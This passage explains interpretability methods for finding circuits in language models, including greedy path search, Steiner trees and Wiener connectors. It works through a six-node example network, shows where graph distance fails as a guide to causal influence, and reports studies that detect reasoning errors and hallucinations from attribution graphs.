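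With one input and one output, the simplest connector is a single path. With more inputs or outputs, many connectors are possible, and the result depends on what the search minimises. A Steiner tree minimises total edge length, while a Wiener connector minimises the sum of the distances between all pairs of its nodes.

### Following the strongest contributions backwards

Even a small model has too many paths to check one by one. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through one of 12 attention heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 routes per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the 12 layers, before counting token positions.

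Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this with a greedy search, which keeps only the best options at each step. It works backwards from a target, such as a transcoder feature that is active at one token:

1. Calculate how much every earlier feature, every attention head and the token embedding contribute to the target. A head gets a separate value for each token it takes information from.
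2. Keep the N largest contributions. Each one is now a path with a single edge.
3. Extend every path by one step in the same way, from its earliest node. A new node's score is its contribution to the original target through that path alone.
4. Keep the N best of the longer paths and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Merge all the saved paths into one graph. A node's score in this graph is the sum over the different paths that start at that node, with each path counted once.

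In the example network with N = 1, the search starts at y, picks d (which contributes 3), and continues to c and x, returning x→c→d→y. With N = 3 it also finds the path through a and the direct edge x→y. It misses the path through b because the published pseudocode ranks contributions by their signed values, which puts b's −2 below the 0.1 from x→y.

The search can also miss strong paths that cancel each other out. Suppose a and b sent their signals to y through a shared node m. The contribution of m would be 2 − 2 = 0, so the search would drop m and never reach the two paths behind it.

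Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by interpreting features "blind", without reading the text that activates them. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the search led back to earlier features for a semicolon at the current token, a year one token before, a surname before that, and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations with several references. The texts that activate it most, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this.

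On the greater-than task, the search pointed to features in the layer 10 MLP, activated through one attention head in layer 9. Earlier researchers had found the same route by hand. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that these are a few qualitative cases. The method also treats attention patterns as fixed. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) has since used the same search on longer outputs, building a separate graph for each step of a model's written reasoning.

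### Removing one whole path

The greedy search depends on transcoders to make contributions linear. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (isolating path effects), score paths in the original model instead. Patching an edge changes the receiving node's output, and that change then spreads along every route to the logits. To measure one path alone, IPE passes the change only to the next node on the path. If node i normally has input xᵢ and computes fᵢ, the change in its output is

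Δᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ + Δᵢ₋₁) − fᵢ(xᵢ)

where Δᵢ₋₁ is the change in the previous node's output. The calculation starts by removing the input's signal, or by replacing it with the corrupted one, and ends at the logits. For the path x→a→y, removing x's signal changes a by −1 and y by −2, so the path's effect is 2.

IPE also searches backwards from the logits. It extends a partial path only if the path's effect is above a threshold, because it assumes that extending a path cannot increase its effect. This assumption fails at a node like m, where two large effects cancel.

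On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, but only 47.6% of the edges. The method was the path-scoring entry in the 2025 shared task, where it did well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in Qwen-2.5, which has many more layers.

### Skill paths

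A path that matters for one answer may reflect several abilities. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method meant to isolate the paths for a single "skill". One example is induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" when "A" comes up again. Given "Generate a question with a", GPT-2 small predicts "question", but some paths behind that prediction may have nothing to do with induction.

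**Decomposition.** An MLP layer receives the sum of its layer's input X and the attention output attn(X). Because the layer is nonlinear, its output is not simply the sum of what it would produce for each part. Chen and colleagues add a compensation term for the difference:

mlp(attn(X) + X) = mlp(attn(X)) + mlp(X) + compensation

Each route through the layer can then have its own node. The equation is exact, but the compensation term depends on both inputs, so any effect of their interaction belongs to neither route.

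**Pruning.** ACDC finds a circuit for every group of ten texts, which gives a large set of circuits instead of one average.

Each text has two altered versions. The "background" text still involves the other abilities but not the target skill, and the "self" text is used to test what the model would predict from the last token alone. A path's skill effect is the share of samples in which the path appears in the original text's circuit but in neither altered version's circuit. Paths with a skill effect above a threshold count as skill paths. Chen and colleagues found the best trade-off at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.7.

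To test the result, they deleted the skill paths from the circuits, 325 to 622 of them depending on the skill, and checked how often the model still gave its original prediction. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 0% and 8%. Deleting 500 random paths left it at 18% to 30%, so the skill paths clearly matter more than random ones, although deleting just 50 random paths cut accuracy to about half. However, deleting the paths for any one skill also destroyed the other skills, so the test can't show that a path serves a particular skill.

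Chen and colleagues also argue that complex skills contain simpler ones. They report that 74% of the edges in the induction paths also occur in the paths for the simpler skill of passing on information about the previous token. This percentage measures how much of induction lies inside the simpler skill. Testing whether induction contains the simpler skill would require the share of the simpler skill's edges that also occur in the induction paths.

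Skill paths deliberately leave out the background and last-token effects, so they do not reproduce the model's output by themselves, and Chen and colleagues don't apply the usual faithfulness tests to them. They studied only GPT-2 small. The search time grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of components.

### Steiner trees

Separate paths work poorly when there are several terminals. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a researcher might choose the tokens "Dallas" and "capital" and the answer "Austin" as terminals. The best path from "Dallas" to "Austin" and the best path from "capital" to "Austin" may share no intermediate nodes, even if the model combines the two pieces of information somewhere.

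A Steiner tree joins all the terminals with the smallest total edge length, and it may pass through other nodes. *NeuroPrim* (2022) notes two special cases that have fast algorithms. With two terminals, the problem is to find a shortest path, and if every node is a terminal, it is to find a minimum spanning tree. In general, finding a Steiner tree is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

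Biologists have used a related method to find missing members of signalling pathways. *Finding undetected protein associations in cell signaling by belief propagation* (2011) uses a yeast network of about 5,000 proteins and 22,000 interactions. Well-confirmed interactions have low weights, and each protein has a prize of −log p, where p is the p-value of the change in its gene's activity. The method looks for a tree with large prizes and low total weight, so it can leave out a protein if connecting it would add too much weight.

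Each edge in a Steiner tree counts once towards the tree's total weight, however many nodes depend on it. This favours sharing, because a second terminal that joins an existing branch adds only the edges needed to reach that branch. It also allows long detours between terminals. If one chain of edges passes through all the terminals, the Steiner tree may be that chain, even though the terminals at its two ends are very far apart.

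### The minimum Wiener connector

Ruchansky, Bonchi and colleagues (2015), in *The Minimum Wiener Connector Problem*, proposed an objective that discourages such chains. It uses the Wiener index, which the chemist Harry Wiener introduced in 1947 to describe the shapes of molecules. For a graph H, the index is

W(H) = sum over all pairs of nodes u, v in H of d_H(u, v)

where d_H(u, v) is the length of the shortest path between u and v that stays inside H. The minimum Wiener connector is the connector with the smallest index. It contains every edge of the original graph between the nodes it selects, since an extra edge can only shorten distances.

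The Wiener index equals the number of node pairs multiplied by the average distance between the nodes in a pair. Adding a node creates new pairs, so it is worth including only if it shortens existing distances by more than the new pairs add. Minimizing the index therefore keeps the subgraph small without a separate size limit.

Ruchansky and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten terminals in a line. The Steiner tree is the line, with a Wiener index of 165. Two other nodes, r₁ and r₂, provide shortcuts between terminals.

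| Connector | Nodes | Pairs | Average distance | Wiener index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten terminals only | 10 | 45 | 3.67 | 165 |
| With r₁ or r₂ | 11 | 55 | 2.75 | 151 |
| With both | 12 | 66 | 2.15 | 142 |

The best connector includes both hubs, although each adds a node and several edges. The gap widens in larger graphs. A line of 100 terminals has a Wiener index of 166,650, but adding a single hub connected to all of them lowers it to 9,901.

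The minimum Wiener connector therefore favours nodes that many short routes pass through. Ruchansky and colleagues tested this on a network of 15,312 human proteins, using proteins linked to cancer and Alzheimer's disease as terminals. The connector joined BMP1 to the other terminals through p53, a central protein in cancer. Earlier biological studies had also linked BMP1 to cancer. They chose the terminals because researchers had already studied them, so the example only checks the method against known results.

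### How hard the problem is

Finding the minimum Wiener connector is NP-hard. The proof starts from another hard problem, vertex cover, which asks for the fewest nodes that touch every edge of a graph. Ruchansky and colleagues turn any such graph into a new one:

- The new graph has a root, one node for each original node, and one node for each original edge.
- The root has a link to every node that stands for an original node. Each of those has links to the nodes that stand for its edges.
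- The terminals are the root and all the nodes that stand for edges.

To connect the terminals, a connector has to include a vertex cover, which is a set of original nodes that touches every original edge. If it uses t original nodes and the original graph has m edges, its Wiener index is close to t² + 3mt + 2m². A smaller cover gives a smaller index, so a fast exact method for Wiener connectors would also solve the vertex cover problem.

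Unless P = NP, the proof also rules out polynomial-time algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the minimum Wiener index, but not ones that stay within some fixed factor of it.

If the number of terminals is fixed, an algorithm can find the best connector in polynomial time by trying all possible sets of junctions. This works because the best connector needs only a limited number of junctions, and every other node lies on a shortest path between two of them. Ruchansky and colleagues consider this method impractical. With exactly two terminals in a graph without edge lengths, any shortest path between them is optimal.

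### An approximation algorithm

The Wiener index involves every pair of nodes in a subgraph that the algorithm has yet to find. Ruchansky and colleagues replace it with something simpler. Let n be the number of nodes in a connector H, and let D be the total distance from its most central node to all the others. Then

W(H) ≤ n × D ≤ 2W(H)

A connector with a small n × D therefore has a fairly small Wiener index. The product is still difficult to minimise because both n and D are unknown, so the algorithm minimises the sum λn + D/λ instead. For the right λ, a connector that makes this sum small also makes the product small. The sum is easier to work with because each node adds its own cost of λ + d/λ, where d is the node's distance from the centre.

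The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the distance from every terminal to every node in the graph.
2. Choose one terminal r as the centre, and choose a value for λ.
3. Give each edge between nodes u and v the cost λ + max(d(r, u), d(r, v))/λ. This moves the node costs onto the edges.
4. Find an approximate Steiner tree for the terminals with these costs. A fast algorithm by Mehlhorn guarantees a tree at most twice as expensive as the best one.
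5. Check whether any node is much further from r in the tree than in the full graph. If so, add shorter routes until no distance is more than 1 + √2 times the original.
6. Repeat for every terminal and for a series of λ values, each 1 + β times the last. Return the tree with the smallest n × D.

The most central node may not be a terminal, but trying only terminals as centres increases the bound by at most a factor of three. Altogether, the index of the result is at most 792(1 + β)² times the smallest possible. With β = 1, the value they suggest as an example, the bound is 3,168 times the optimum. The running time is

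O(|Q| (|E| log|V| + |V| log²|V|))

for |Q| terminals, |E| edges and |V| nodes. This is roughly proportional to the number of terminals times the size of the graph.

A guarantee of 3,168 is too weak to be useful in practice, but the algorithm did far better in tests. Ruchansky and colleagues compared it on four small networks with an integer program, which can prove how close a solution is to the best. With three terminals, the algorithm found the optimum every time, and with five it was never more than 5% above it. Its worst result was with 20 terminals in a network of 115 nodes, where its index was 16.5% higher than the best the program found.

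They also compared it with Mehlhorn's Steiner tree algorithm on six larger networks, with ten terminals each. The Wiener connectors always had a lower Wiener index and, on average, no more nodes. On the yeast network, both methods returned 24 nodes, but the index was 931 for the Wiener connector and 1,259 for the Steiner tree. A true Steiner tree has the fewest nodes possible, so the Wiener connectors could be smaller only because Mehlhorn's algorithm is approximate.

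### Leaving some terminals unconnected

A connector must include every terminal, even one that the researcher chose by mistake. In Ruchansky, Bonchi and colleagues (2017), in *To Be Connected, or Not to Be Connected*, the same group of researchers dropped this requirement. Their minimum inefficiency subgraph still contains all the terminals, but it may leave some of them isolated or divide them into separate groups. Each pair of nodes at distance d has a cost of

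1 − 1/d

Neighbours therefore cost 0, nodes two steps apart cost 1/2, and an unconnected pair costs 1. The objective is the sum over all pairs.

If two terminals have no direct edge but one intermediate node joins them, the penalties for the three pairs sum to 0 + 0 + 1/2 = 0.5. Leaving the terminals unconnected has a penalty of 1, so it's better to connect them. If the route needs two intermediate nodes, the penalties for the six pairs sum to 1.67, so it's better to leave the terminals unconnected. That would be a drawback for circuits, where a real mechanism may well have three or more steps.

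Minimising inefficiency is NP-hard even if no two nodes are more than three steps apart. The proposed algorithm starts from a Wiener connector and removes one non-terminal at a time, always choosing the removal that leaves the lowest inefficiency. Once only the terminals remain, it returns the best subgraph it passed through. In tests on small artificial networks, this matched an exhaustive search over all possible removals in 99% of cases. The exhaustive search also started from the Wiener connector, so neither method could find a solution outside it.

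Ruchansky and colleagues also tried the method on a map of 638 areas of the human brain, with terminals involved in memory and movement, emotion, and vision. It added one node, which joined the memory and movement areas, and left the other groups separate. Applied to a prompt, a method like this could show that one chosen word plays no part in the answer, whereas a Wiener connector would have to include a path to that word regardless.

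### Adapting connectors to neural networks

No published study appears to have used Wiener connectors on a neural network, so what follows is a proposal. Researchers have tried other tools from graph theory on these networks. Tan and colleagues trained graph neural networks to recognise circuits, and *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* presents a program that looks for small recurring patterns in attribution graphs from Neuronpedia. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) argues for borrowing such tools from research on brain networks, along with what is known about how they fail. It also argues for using "null models", randomised graphs that show which patterns would arise by chance.

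The original Wiener problem has undirected edges that all have the same length. Neural networks differ in direction, strength and sign.

Treating the edges as undirected creates routes that no signal can take. In the example network, the shortest undirected route between a and d is a–y–d, which follows a→y forwards and then d→y backwards, although neither a nor d can affect the other. If only forward paths are allowed, two nodes on parallel branches are infinitely far apart, so any connector that contains both has an infinite Wiener index.

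One solution is to leave unreachable pairs out of the sum and require a path from every input terminal to the output. Summing only the distances between terminals would not work on its own, because additional nodes would carry no penalty and the whole network would be among the best solutions.

**Strength.** Counting edges is of little use in a transformer, where the residual stream gives nearly every component a direct edge to every later one. A useful length should be short for a strong connection and long for a weak one. The normalised weights used to prune attribution graphs provide a starting point:

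length(s→t) = −ln(|A(s→t)| / total absolute weight entering t)

where A(s→t) is the edge's weight and the fraction is its share of t's input. The logarithm turns products into sums, so the path with the largest product of shares is also the one with the smallest total length. A share is at most 1, which means that no length is negative. An edge that provides a node's entire input has a length of 0.

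These lengths ignore signs, as the pruning method does. Deleting all the negative edges would also remove paths with two negative edges, which have a positive effect overall. To find the strongest positive path, a program can make two copies of every node, one for positive running products and one for negative ones, and have each negative edge cross from one copy to the other. This works for a single path, but a connector would also need a rule for nodes whose two copies are both selected.

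The algorithm's guaranteed factor of 792(1 + β)² no longer applies after these changes. The step that moves costs from nodes to edges relies on neighbours differing by at most 1 in their distance from the centre, which is not true with logarithmic lengths, and Mehlhorn's algorithm assumes undirected edges. For a heavily pruned attribution graph with a few dozen nodes, an integer program might find the exact optimum instead.

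### Connectors in the example network

The terminals here are the input x and the output y. The absolute weights entering y add up to 7.1, so the edges into y have these lengths:

- d→y: −ln(3/7.1) = 0.86
- a→y and b→y: −ln(2/7.1) = 1.27
- x→y: −ln(0.1/7.1) = 4.26

All the other edges have length 0, because each is its target's only input.

| Nodes | Wiener index, counting edges | Wiener index, log lengths | Smallest tree, log lengths |
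|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | 1 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| {x, a, y} | 3 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| {x, b, y} | 3 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| {x, c, d, y} | 8 | 2.58 | 0.86 |

If every edge counts as one step, the minimum Wiener connector is {x, y}, joined by the weakest edge in the network. That edge contributes only 0.1 to the full output of 3.1. With logarithmic lengths, {x, a, y} and {x, b, y} tie for the lowest Wiener index, although a raises the output and b lowers it. With the same lengths, the Steiner tree is the chain x–c–d–y, which is also the shortest path.

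The Wiener connector and the shortest path differ here even though there are only two terminals, which could not happen in a graph without edge lengths. A formula that Abu-Affash, Carmi and colleagues (2023) use in *Geometric Spanning Trees Minimizing the Wiener Index* shows why. In a tree, each edge's contribution to the Wiener index is its length multiplied by the number of nodes on one side and the number on the other. In the chain, the edge d–y separates three nodes from one, so it contributes 3 × 1 × 0.86 = 2.58. On the path through a, the edge a–y separates two nodes from one, so it contributes 2 × 1 × 1.27 = 2.53. The chain's additional intermediate node raises its Wiener index, although it adds no length to the path.

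A margin of 0.05 is easy to reverse. The next table shows how small changes to the network or to how lengths are calculated affect the index.

| Change | {x, a, y} | {x, c, d, y} | {x, y} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.58 | 4.26 |
| Weight of b→y becomes −1.6 | 2.42 | 2.41 | 4.20 |
| Negative weights set to zero | 1.87 | 1.59 | 3.93 |
| c and d merged into one node | 2.53 | 1.72 | 4.26 |
| 1 added to every edge length | 6.53 | 12.58 | 5.26 |

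Weakening b→y moves the chain into first place, although neither of the top two connectors contains b. The edge affects them only through the total weight entering y. Merging c and d has a larger effect, even though it leaves the calculation unchanged. Researchers make this kind of change to an attribution graph when they combine features into a supernode or replace per-layer transcoders with cross-layer ones.

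Adding 1 to every length puts a fixed penalty on each step. The minimum Wiener connector is then {x, y} again, and the Steiner tree changes from the chain to a path through a or b. Each of these conventions is defensible, so a connector from a real attribution graph would be more convincing if it stayed the same under several of them.

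## Where graph distance and causal influence come apart

Shortest paths, Steiner trees and Wiener connectors all select nodes by distance. They can find circuits only if nodes close to the terminals influence the output more than distant ones do. This assumption often fails in neural networks, and even the six-node example network contains several counterexamples.

### The assumption

Take one input x and one output y. For any other node v, let D(v) be the length of the shortest route from x to y that passes through v. Let T(v) be the total effect of v, the amount by which the output falls when a researcher patches v with its corrupted value. The assumption is then

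if D(u) < D(v), then |T(u)| ≥ |T(v)|.

A connector's nodes must also reproduce the output together when everything else is ablated. A set of nodes may fail to do this even if each one is important individually.

| Node | D(v), counting edges | D(v), log lengths | T(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1.27 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1.27 | −2 |
| c | 3 | 0.86 | 3 |
| d | 3 | 0.86 | 3 |

If every edge counts as one step, the ranking is backwards, because c and d have the larger effects but lie on the longer route. Logarithmic lengths, which make strong edges short, rank the nodes correctly here.

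### Hop distance in a residual network

Hop distance is the number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes. In a transformer, every attention head and MLP layer receives the embedding directly through the residual stream and adds its output directly to the sum that determines the logits. The shortest path from the embedding to the logits through any of these components therefore has two edges. This is true of all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small, so hop distance can't rank them. The shortest path overall is a single edge that skips every layer.

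Graph distance depends on how the researcher draws the graph, because several graphs can be faithful to the same computation, as Conmy and colleagues note. If the graph had one node for the running sum after each layer, a signal from layer 1 would have to pass through a chain of sums to reach layer 9.

Direct edges in attribution graphs can also hide important steps. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The features for Michael Jordan have direct edges to the "basketball" logit, but they also act through a group of basketball-related features. A search for the path with the fewest edges would take the direct route and leave out this group, even though suppressing it had a large effect on the logit.

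### Many weak paths can outweigh a strong one

In a linear network, the total effect of one node on another is a sum with one term for each path between them. The shortest path corresponds to only one of those terms, even when edge lengths are logarithmic.

Suppose one path contributes 0.05 and a hundred others contribute 0.01 each. The strongest path then provides less than 5% of the total of 1.05. If the hundred weaker paths all pass through a node m, its total effect is 1, twenty times that of a node that is only on the strongest path. But m is further away, at a distance of −ln 0.01 = 4.6 compared with −ln 0.05 = 3.0.

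Recovering 90% of the total would take 91 of the 101 paths. The circuit can still be small, because paths can share nodes. Two layers of ten nodes each, with every node in the first connected to every node in the second, contain a hundred paths but only twenty nodes. If the paths share no nodes, no small subgraph can account for the effect.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied how path length affects gradients in an image classifier with 54 residual modules. A signal can pass through each module or skip it, which gives 2⁵⁴ paths. The researchers sampled paths of each length and measured how much gradient reached the input along each one. The gradient fell roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path.

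Although an average short path carries more gradient than an average long one, there are far more paths of medium length than short ones. Only 54 paths pass through one module, while about 96 billion pass through 11. Veit and colleagues multiplied the number of paths of each length by their average gradient and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths with 5 to 17 modules. Only 0.45% of all paths fall in this range, and most of the rest are longer.

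Suppose each module on a path passes on a quarter of the gradient. The 54 one-module paths then contribute 54 × 0.25 = 13.5. A single 11-module path contributes 0.25¹¹, or about 0.00000024, but the 96 billion such paths together contribute about 23,000. One-module paths provide less than 0.01% of the total across all paths, while paths with 5 to 17 modules provide about 97%.

Veit and colleagues then trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen modules at a time, which kept most paths within the effective range. Its error rate was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, so the longest paths were not needed. Their experiments concern training gradients in image classifiers, not the effects of patching in language models. Multiplying the number of paths by their average gradient size also ignores any cancellation between paths.

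### Cancellation and broken chains

Two strong paths with opposite signs can cancel, as those through a and b do. Removing c, d and the direct edge from the example network would leave only these two paths and reduce x's effect on y from 3.1 to zero. The logarithmic distance from x to y would nevertheless shrink from 0.86 to −ln 0.5 = 0.69, because each path would supply half of the absolute input to y.

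Whether a negative edge increases or decreases the output measure depends on which measure is used. In the Michael Jordan graph, the basketball features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Both kinds of edge increase the difference between the two logits. A search that discards negative edges would lose part of the reason the "basketball" logit is higher.

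The first node in a chain of strong edges can also have no effect on the last. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this non-transitivity. Suppose m = x + z and y = min(m, 2), with clean values x = 1 and z = 2 and corrupted values of zero. Corrupting x lowers m from 3 to 2, and corrupting m lowers y from 2 to 0, but corrupting x alone leaves y at 2.

- Patching x lowers m from 3 to 2.
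- Patching m lowers y from 2 to 0.
- Patching x leaves y at 2.

When two connected edges each have an effect but the first node has no effect on the last, a method that tests one step at a time would still join the edges into a path. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* notes that this complicates the interpretation of deep causal graphs, where a claim about an input and an output may depend on many separate steps. The problem can't occur on the single paths of the example network, because the product of several nonzero weights is never zero.

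### How much of the output each connector recovers

The connectors in the example network can now be tested like any other proposed circuit. Each test keeps the connector's nodes and all the edges between them, and sets everything else to its corrupted value of zero.

| Nodes kept | Which search selects them | Output | Share of 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | Wiener connector, counting edges | 0.1 | 3% |
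| {x, a, y} | Wiener connector, log lengths (tied) | 2.1 | 68% |
| {x, b, y} | Wiener connector, log lengths (tied) | −1.9 | −61% |
| {x, c, d, y} | Steiner tree or shortest path, log lengths | 3.1 | 100% |

The Wiener connector based on counting edges recovers almost nothing. With logarithmic lengths, the result depends on how the program breaks a tie between two subgraphs whose outputs have opposite signs. The Steiner tree does best. Its three edges give an output of 3, or 3.1 with the direct edge between its terminals included.

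Even the perfect score depends on the effects of a and b cancelling. If the weight of b→y were −1 instead of −2, the full output would be 4.1, and the chain would still be the Steiner tree but would recover only 76% of that output.

Logarithmic lengths therefore repair some of the failures of hop distance and leave others:

| Failure | Do log lengths repair it? |
|---|---|
| A weak direct edge looks short | Yes |
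| A chain of strong edges looks long | Yes for shortest paths and Steiner trees, but the Wiener index still penalises extra nodes |
| Many weak paths add up to a large effect | No, because the distance depends only on the strongest path |
| Paths with opposite signs cancel | No, because the lengths use absolute values |
| Strong edges form a chain with no overall effect | No, because each length describes one step |

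### Measures that count every path

The influence score used to prune attribution graphs adds up all the paths between two nodes instead of choosing the shortest. Ameisen and colleagues checked it by ablating features and measuring how the activations of later features changed. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Influence is therefore useful for predicting what an intervention will do, but it doesn't replace running the intervention.

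They also weight path lengths by influence. In the example network, paths with one edge carry 1.4% of the influence of x on y, and paths with up to two edges carry 58%. The influence-weighted average path length is 2.4 edges, whereas the hop distance is 1.

Network scientists use other measures that count more than one path. **Communicability** adds up paths of every length but divides the contribution of a path with k edges by k!, so longer paths count for much less. **Resistance distance** treats the graph as an electrical circuit, where an edge with weight w can be given a resistance of 1/|w|. Resistances add up along a path, and parallel paths lower the total. The next table compares these measures using absolute weights and shows what each route from x to y contributes.

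| Measure | Through a | Through b | Through c and d | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 2 | −2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Influence score | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Communicability | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Conductance (1/resistance) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.1 |

The conductances add up to 1.86, so the resistance distance is 1/1.86 = 0.54. Communicability and resistance distance both rank the chain below the routes through a and b, because they penalise its extra step. Only the influence score ranks the routes correctly by strength, and none of the three measures shows that b lowers the output. Resistance distance also ignores the direction of edges, so in a larger graph it can count routes that no signal can take.

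These measures are most useful when many weak routes run in parallel and mostly have the same sign. If each of the 101 paths in the earlier example were a single edge, their total conductance would be 1.05, which equals the total effect. A shortest-path search would return only the path that contributes 0.05.

In a linear network, the path sum is exact if it keeps the signs and the original weights. Comparing signed and unsigned sums can also reveal cancellation. The routes through a and b together have an unsigned influence of 0.56 but a signed sum of zero, which is a reason to examine the two paths separately.

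These measures only assign scores to nodes or pairs of nodes. A researcher still has to decide which ones to keep and test the resulting subgraph.

### Detecting reasoning errors from graph structure

Although distance is a poor guide to which nodes matter, the overall structure of a graph may still indicate whether a computation was correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders, built an attribution graph for each step of its written reasoning, pruned each graph to 80% of the total influence, and trained a classifier to predict whether the step was correct.

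The classifier used three groups of features:

- **Global statistics**, such as the number of active features and the probability of the predicted token.
- **Node statistics**, such as the average and maximum activation and influence.
- **Topological statistics**, such as how densely the graph is connected and which nodes lie on many shortest paths.

The tasks were Boolean expressions, arithmetic, and school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. A program checked the first two kinds. For GSM8K, a larger language model judged each step, and the researchers reviewed many of the labels by hand. The baselines used output probabilities or the model's hidden activations. The table gives the AUROC for picking out incorrect steps, where guessing scores 0.5.

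| Task | Graph classifier | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.626 |

Topology contributed little to these results. On arithmetic, removing the topological features lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.883. Much of the information therefore came from how active and influential individual features were.

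The patterns also transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best baseline, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.458 on Boolean expressions, worse than guessing. The classifiers evidently learned what errors look like in particular tasks rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning. Training on all three tasks together largely solved this problem, with scores of 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on GSM8K. But only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were incorrect, so even a classifier with a fairly good AUROC would raise mostly false alarms there.

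The researchers also corrected an error by intervening on the model. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), the model added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active late-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model got the right answer. This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the mistake but no evidence that the graph's topology did, because the researchers found the feature through its activation and changed only that activation.

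### Failures with retrieved documents

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to study a different kind of error. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt, but the model may answer incorrectly even when the documents contain the answer.

They gave Llama-3 8B Instruct questions from three datasets that require combining facts from several passages. For each dataset, they compared the graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, as judged by another language model. They merged the features at each token position, so the nodes of these graphs are tokens. Correct answers differed from incorrect ones in several ways:

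- The longest directed path was longer.
- Nodes had more edges, and fewer groups of three nodes had no edges between them.
- The highest PageRank score was lower. PageRank is high for a node that receives links from other high-scoring nodes, so a lower maximum means that influence is less concentrated on one node.

The same patterns appeared in Qwen-3 8B. They don't support a general preference for short paths. If correct answers involve longer chains of processing, a search that minimises distance may remove the steps that distinguish them from mistakes. However, the length of the longest path is the number of edges in it, regardless of their strength, so a single weak edge can extend it. A longer written answer also adds nodes and allows longer paths, which could explain part of the difference.

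Guo and colleagues then trained a graph neural network to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with 500 graphs for training and validation and 500 for testing in each dataset. On average, the network classified answers 11.53% more accurately than the model did when asked whether its own answer was correct. That was the only baseline, so we can't tell from this comparison whether using the graph improves on a simpler classifier trained on activations.

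They also changed the attention weights during generation on 667 questions whose documents included both useful and distracting passages. In early layers, they strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened attention between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which supports their view that the model often neglects the question and relies too much on superficially relevant text. The experiment did not change path length and concentration of influence separately, so it doesn't show that either one causes errors.

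Several studies have found similar signals in hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model. They build their graphs in very different ways:

- Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, connected tokens by attention and trained a graph neural network that outperformed other leading detectors. Their graphs also contain activations, so the improvement does not come from structure alone.
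- *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) found information bottlenecks in the attention graphs of three model families, but the exact pattern depended on the architecture.
- *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) used graphs of correlations between neurons. Classifiers based on these graphs did better than classifiers that had only simple word statistics, in all three models tested. The paper presents this as evidence that the graphs are informative, and does not propose them as a competitive detector.
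- *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers from Gemma 3 4B and found average differences in properties such as path depth and the number of layers a path spans.

### Circuit Fingerprints

Another approach looks for circuits using the directions of a network's activation vectors rather than distances in a graph. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) proposes that a model processes an answer token along the same pathways it uses to output that token. If so, running the model on the token "Paris" alone should reveal which components help it answer "Paris" to a question about France.

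Their method compares two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome":

1. Run each answer token through the model alone and subtract the resulting final-layer vectors. The difference, Δr, is the direction that separates the two answers.
2. Run a clean and a corrupted prompt, such as questions about France and Italy, and record the change Δo in each component's output.
3. Score each component by how far its change points in the answer direction.
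4. Calculate how much each earlier component contributes to the relevant input of each later one. Work backwards from the last layer and add these indirect contributions to the earlier components' scores.

The score in step 3 is

S = Δo · (Wᵀ Δr / ‖Δr‖)

where W is the matrix that converts the component's output into a residual stream vector. The scores of all components add up to the total change in the answer direction. Step 4 then adds up indirect contributions over many routes, so a component does not need to be close to the output to score highly.

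Saurez and colleagues tested the method on Mary-and-John sentences, subject–verb agreement and multiple-choice questions, using four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better. The average CMD over the 11 combinations of model and task was 0.06 for their method, 0.05 for EAP and 0.03 for EAP-IG. The largest gap was on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.2 1B, where their method and EAP both scored 0.13 and EAP-IG scored 0.05.

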